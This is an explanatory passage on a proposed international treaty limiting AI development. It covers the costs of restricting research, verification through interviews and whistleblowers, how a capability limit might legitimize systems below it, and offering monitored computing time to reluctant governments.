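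Restricting AI research would burden researchers, including some with no interest in superintelligence. An approved list would exclude useful methods until officials had examined them. Verification would involve intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers, and governments could misuse those powers. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" and acknowledge the danger of authoritarian abuse, but argue that an uncontrolled race is more dangerous. They think verification is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Those people would have to accept much closer supervision than most scientists do.

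The easiest option is to add a clause stating that systems below the limit are not necessarily safe, that no party has a right or duty to reach the limit, and that governments may impose stricter rules. Regulators could then act against a dangerous model without first proving that it had exceeded the limit. The European Commission already has a similar power over models below its compute threshold.

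A treaty's wording alone might do little to keep its limit from legitimizing systems below it. Ford spoke of an obligation to stay up to the Vladivostok ceiling, although the accord contained none. Companies would also want to know that a system below the limit was legal before spending money on it. If a government refused to assure them of this, they would have less reason to support the treaty.

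The same problem would arise between countries, because a clause denying them a general right to develop AI would weaken offers like MIRI's promise of AI infrastructure, which is meant to attract reluctant governments. Negotiators could instead promise specific services, such as a fixed amount of computing time in a monitored data centre, and let the promise lapse if a country broke the rules. These services would be easier to limit than a general right, but a government that depended on them would have to trust the countries running the data centre.
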